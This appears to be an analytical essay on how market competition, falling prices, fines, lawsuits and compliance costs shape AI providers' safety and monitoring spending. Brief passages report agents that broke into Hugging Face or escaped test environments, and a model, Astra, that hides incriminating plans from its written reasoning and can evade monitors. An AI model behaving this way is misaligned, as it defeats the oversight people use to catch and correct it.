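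### Pressure on computing, time and rules

Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. But it has also committed to about $800 billion of computing, which it will need years of fast growth to pay for.

Safety work and products compete most directly for computing, because a chip used to monitor an agent can't also be used to answer customers or train the next model. If half of Anthropic's quarterly $10 billion goes on answering customers, screening at 1% of that amount would cost $50 million a quarter, which is small compared with its adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Monitoring at OpenAI's 20% would cost $1 billion, more than half of that profit.

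*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of a regulated lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the loss of service to customers and the delay to new abilities. Taking computing from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it also delays the benefits customers would get from better models. If those benefits are large enough, it is better to take the computing from customers. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

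In Gan's baseline, safety research paid for by customers and concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the size of the gain isn't a forecast. The model is more useful for showing how competition adds to the problem. A regulator can tell a lab to serve its customers a little less, but a lab that did so alone would lose some of them to a rival.

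Lower prices make safety spending harder to afford. Suppose a provider sells a block of tokens for $10. Computing costs $6, monitoring costs 60 cents and everything else costs $2.40, leaving a profit of $1. Dropping the monitoring would raise profit by 60%. If a rival forces the price down by 8%, profit falls to 20 cents, and dropping the monitoring would quadruple it. Some prices are falling. For example, Anthropic cut its charge for reread tokens by 75% in September. But that cut may only have reflected lower costs, and no provider is known to have removed a safety check to match a rival's price.

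The best evidence of a squeeze concerns time. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a model, finding the problems and improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

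Robinson's complaint wouldn't show up in a budget, because a company can double its safety team and still halve the time the team gets to test each model. Robinson saw the launches from the inside, which makes this account better evidence than most, but it is one person's view of one company, and people who resign in protest are likely to be the most critical. Other safety staff have left OpenAI, including its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers, according to The Next Web, but departures alone don't show why people left.

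*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar complaints about Anthropic. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company described its struggle to keep a safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. The company answered that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful.

Written rules have loosened as well. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models grow more capable. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) blames competitive pressure. One rule on new weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build them. It now applies only to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, as Constantin reported. Anthropic says its models may meet the old test but not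 the new one. The higher threshold postpones the cost of stricter safeguards, but it could also be the better rule, since a vague test may catch models that pose little danger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's directors, could have ordered an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hadn't done so.

Mowshowitz also notes that the share-offering document commits Anthropic to slowing down only if the whole industry does, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves. Anthropic comes close to stating plainly that it won't slow down alone because it would lose its position.

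### Models that nobody monitors after release

A company that lets people download a model can't screen what they do with it, so it pays none of the costs in the formula that grow with users. The abuse still happens, but victims, the police and other companies bear the cost. A provider that screens every conversation therefore competes with products whose makers don't pay for screening.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI will "rethink some of those guardrails" as they face open Chinese models that will probably answer anything. The pressure to loosen safeguards is probably strongest where they annoy honest users, such as security engineers whose questions a classifier keeps blocking.

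The Chinese developer Moonshot traded some performance for safety despite competition. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model it released in October 2026. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. That is a real sacrifice in a market where models are ranked by their scores, but the new model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

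Filtering the training data is a fixed cost that Moonshot pays once, however many people download the model. If a developer gives up control of its model at release, its safety spending can work mainly during training, and users can undo part of the filtering by training the model further on the removed material.

### Costs that providers have accepted

OpenAI pays to monitor its internal agents, although it doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030 and is preparing to sell shares. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned training run on hold after its models broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", The Next Web reported. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

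OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival chose not to, yet it kept its customers and released Astra within three weeks. This is some evidence that competition wasn't squeezing safety spending hard, since we would expect a company under that pressure to hide the problem or hurry. It is stronger evidence that incidents raise safety spending, because OpenAI acted after an embarrassing break-in and a test result that triggered its own rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted.

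Spending more on computing for monitoring doesn't guarantee more safety. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. Providers may catch less with the same spending in each new generation of models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost $560 million in lost revenue at the third quarter's pace. A year of screening at 1% would cost about $200 million under the assumptions above. Delaying a release may therefore be the most expensive safety measure, even though the lost revenue doesn't appear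 as spending.

Anthropic's founders are also better protected from investors than most managers. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests with its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects, though the law gives directors wide discretion over how to do so. This arrangement can stop shareholders from demanding cuts, but customers can still leave. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

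### Whether business customers pay for safety

Businesses have good reason to pay for safety that protects them, such as measures that keep an agent from leaking their files, obeying instructions planted in an email or deleting a database. They have much less reason to pay for checks that stop a stranger from building a weapon, because the benefit is spread across everyone. Competition for business customers should therefore lead AI providers to spend more on protecting those customers, but do little to raise spending on protecting the public.

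There is little evidence from actual purchases on whether customers will pay for extra safety. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026 while its safeguards were among the most intrusive on the market, but customers may have bought Claude in spite of them. Growth was also slower than before, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to doubts about the quality of Anthropic's models. To test willingness to pay, a provider would need to sell the same model with and without extra monitoring.

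In 2026 the US government, the largest single customer, punished Anthropic for a safety rule. After the company refused to allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using it, and the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts. Anthropic survived the dispute, which concerned a usage rule rather than safety spending, but a smaller provider that depended on government contracts might not have.

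### Fines and lawsuits as a floor

If customers won't pay to protect other people, courts and regulators can still make neglecting safety expensive. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

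Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over agents that escaped test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law sets no minimum safety standard for the kind of testing in which the worst known incidents happened.

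Whether a fine justifies spending depends on one inequality. Let s be the extra spending as a share of revenue, L the penalty as a share of revenue and d the fall in the yearly chance of the penalty. The spending pays for itself when

d × L > s

If the maximum fine is 3% of revenue, spending another 1% of revenue on safety pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of that fine by more than 33 percentage points, for instance from 50% to under 17%. A provider that puts the chance at 30% would lose money even if the spending removed the risk completely.

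A ban on sales would add to the penalty. If the EU brings in a fifth of a provider's revenue, half of that is profit after computing costs, and the ban lasts six months, the provider loses profit equal to 5% of its yearly revenue. This raises the total penalty to 8%.

| Extra safety spending, share of revenue | Fall in yearly risk needed, 3% fine alone | Fall needed, fine plus six-month restriction |
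|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.5% | 16.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 1% | 33.3 points | 12.5 points |

Fines can therefore do much more to encourage cheap measures, such as screening text for weapons requests, than expensive ones, such as monitoring every agent. Lawsuits and the damage they do to a company's reputation also add to L, but nobody can yet say by how much, since no court has ruled on the states' claims.

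Lawsuits may also discourage research that would prevent harm, unless courts penalise companies for failing to look for dangers. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that people who sue it could use its public statements about the dangers of AI (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). A company that publishes research on a danger gives evidence to people who sue it, while one that never studied the danger can plead ignorance.

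Financial penalties can't fully deter the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. It has no financial reason to prevent the part of a disaster that exceeds its value. Insurers could give it one by charging careless companies more, but Anthropic warns in its filing that insurers, perhaps even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

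### What compliance costs a small provider

Rules bring fixed costs. Suppose a rule requires three teams to keep staff on call day and night, which takes 15 people, and also requires an attack test for each of four new models a year. If each person costs a hypothetical $200,000 a year and each test costs the $170,000 estimated earlier, the total is about $3.7 million a year.

| Provider's yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
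|---|---|
| $20 million | 18% |
| $200 million | 1.8% |
| $67 billion (Anthropic, at the third quarter's pace) | 0.006% |

The smallest provider would have to raise its prices, find a cheaper way to comply or leave the market. EU fines add to its burden because the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, and for one with €50 million it is 30% of turnover. In theory, such a provider should spend 1% of its revenue on safety even if that cuts the risk of the maximum fine by only 3.4 percentage points. But 1% is €500,000, which wouldn't be enough to staff one position around the clock at $200,000 a person.

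These numbers give some support to the charge that large companies ask for regulation to keep out small ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. But it is aimed at frontier labs, and a startup that builds on a rented model would escape most of it. The price the startup pays for the model also includes the provider's safety checks. The most exposed companies are those that train their own models but have few customers to spread the cost across.

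Exempting small providers also has risks, because abusers move to the services with the weakest checks and a small company can release a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do, rather than on revenue or users, would cover that company.

### Common rules, shared tools and published spending

Competition is most damaging when all providers would be better off if everyone were careful, yet each gains by cutting safety spending alone. Suppose two providers each earn $100 million before safety costs, and proper safety work costs $10 million. A provider that skips this work can undercut a careful rival and take $15 million of its profit. Each provider that skips it also causes scandals that cost each company $15 million.

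| | Rival does the work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| You do the work | You earn $90 million | You earn $60 million |
| You skip it | You earn $100 million | You earn $70 million |

Each company earns $10 million more by skipping the safety work, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and earn $70 million each instead of $90 million. An expected penalty of more than $10 million for skipping would make both do the work, and both would earn more. In this case a common minimum rule benefits the companies that have to follow it, which may explain why some of them ask for one.

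Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices are no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets a goal of safe practice everywhere, backed by industry norms and enforced by regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the leaked text of Anthropic's draft bill was stronger than the Frontier Act, a rival proposal, in some ways and weaker in others, and that it would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been no worse. A federal minimum that also stops states from requiring more can lower safety spending in states with stricter rules.

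Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set standards themselves, through a body without government oversight that would launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could move faster than a legislature. But it would have no power to fine a member that cheats, and fines are the part of the remedy that changes the table above. Rivals who agree on joint standards also risk the kind of antitrust suit that closed the advertisers' alliance, and the three might write rules that suit large companies.

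Shared tools lower the cost of safety work. With a free classifier for abuse images or a common list of banned accounts, small providers don't have to pay to build their own. In the example, if a tool cut the cost of the work from $10 million to $4 million, each provider would gain only $4 million by skipping it, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter them. Sharing signals also makes it harder for a banned user to start again with another provider. Providers would still have to pay people to review what the tools flag, as they do with OpenAI's free image classifier.

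Publishing safety spending would let customers, investors and regulators see which providers cut it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to report how computing power is used. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, model, user and type of work, such as research, answering customers or monitoring, and then publish the totals. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in research on more capable models, but it would also show what share of computing goes to monitoring.

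Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version, and that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, it is too coarse to detect cuts in safety research, which took 6% of Anthropic's research computing and so a smaller share of its total. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety. And a provider that learned to screen at a tenth of the cost would appear to have cut its safety effort, as Anthropic would have when it replaced its first classifiers.

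Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" that covers the costs its products impose on others, who checks the AI, and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Regulators could also ask providers for safety results, which are harder to fake than budgets. These could include the share of planted violations that a provider's checks catch, the time from an incident to its discovery, and the share of flagged cases that people review. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its own risk teams, and they could verify such figures. If a rule set minimums for these results, with a penalty larger than the saving from missing them, providers could still compete on how cheaply they met them.
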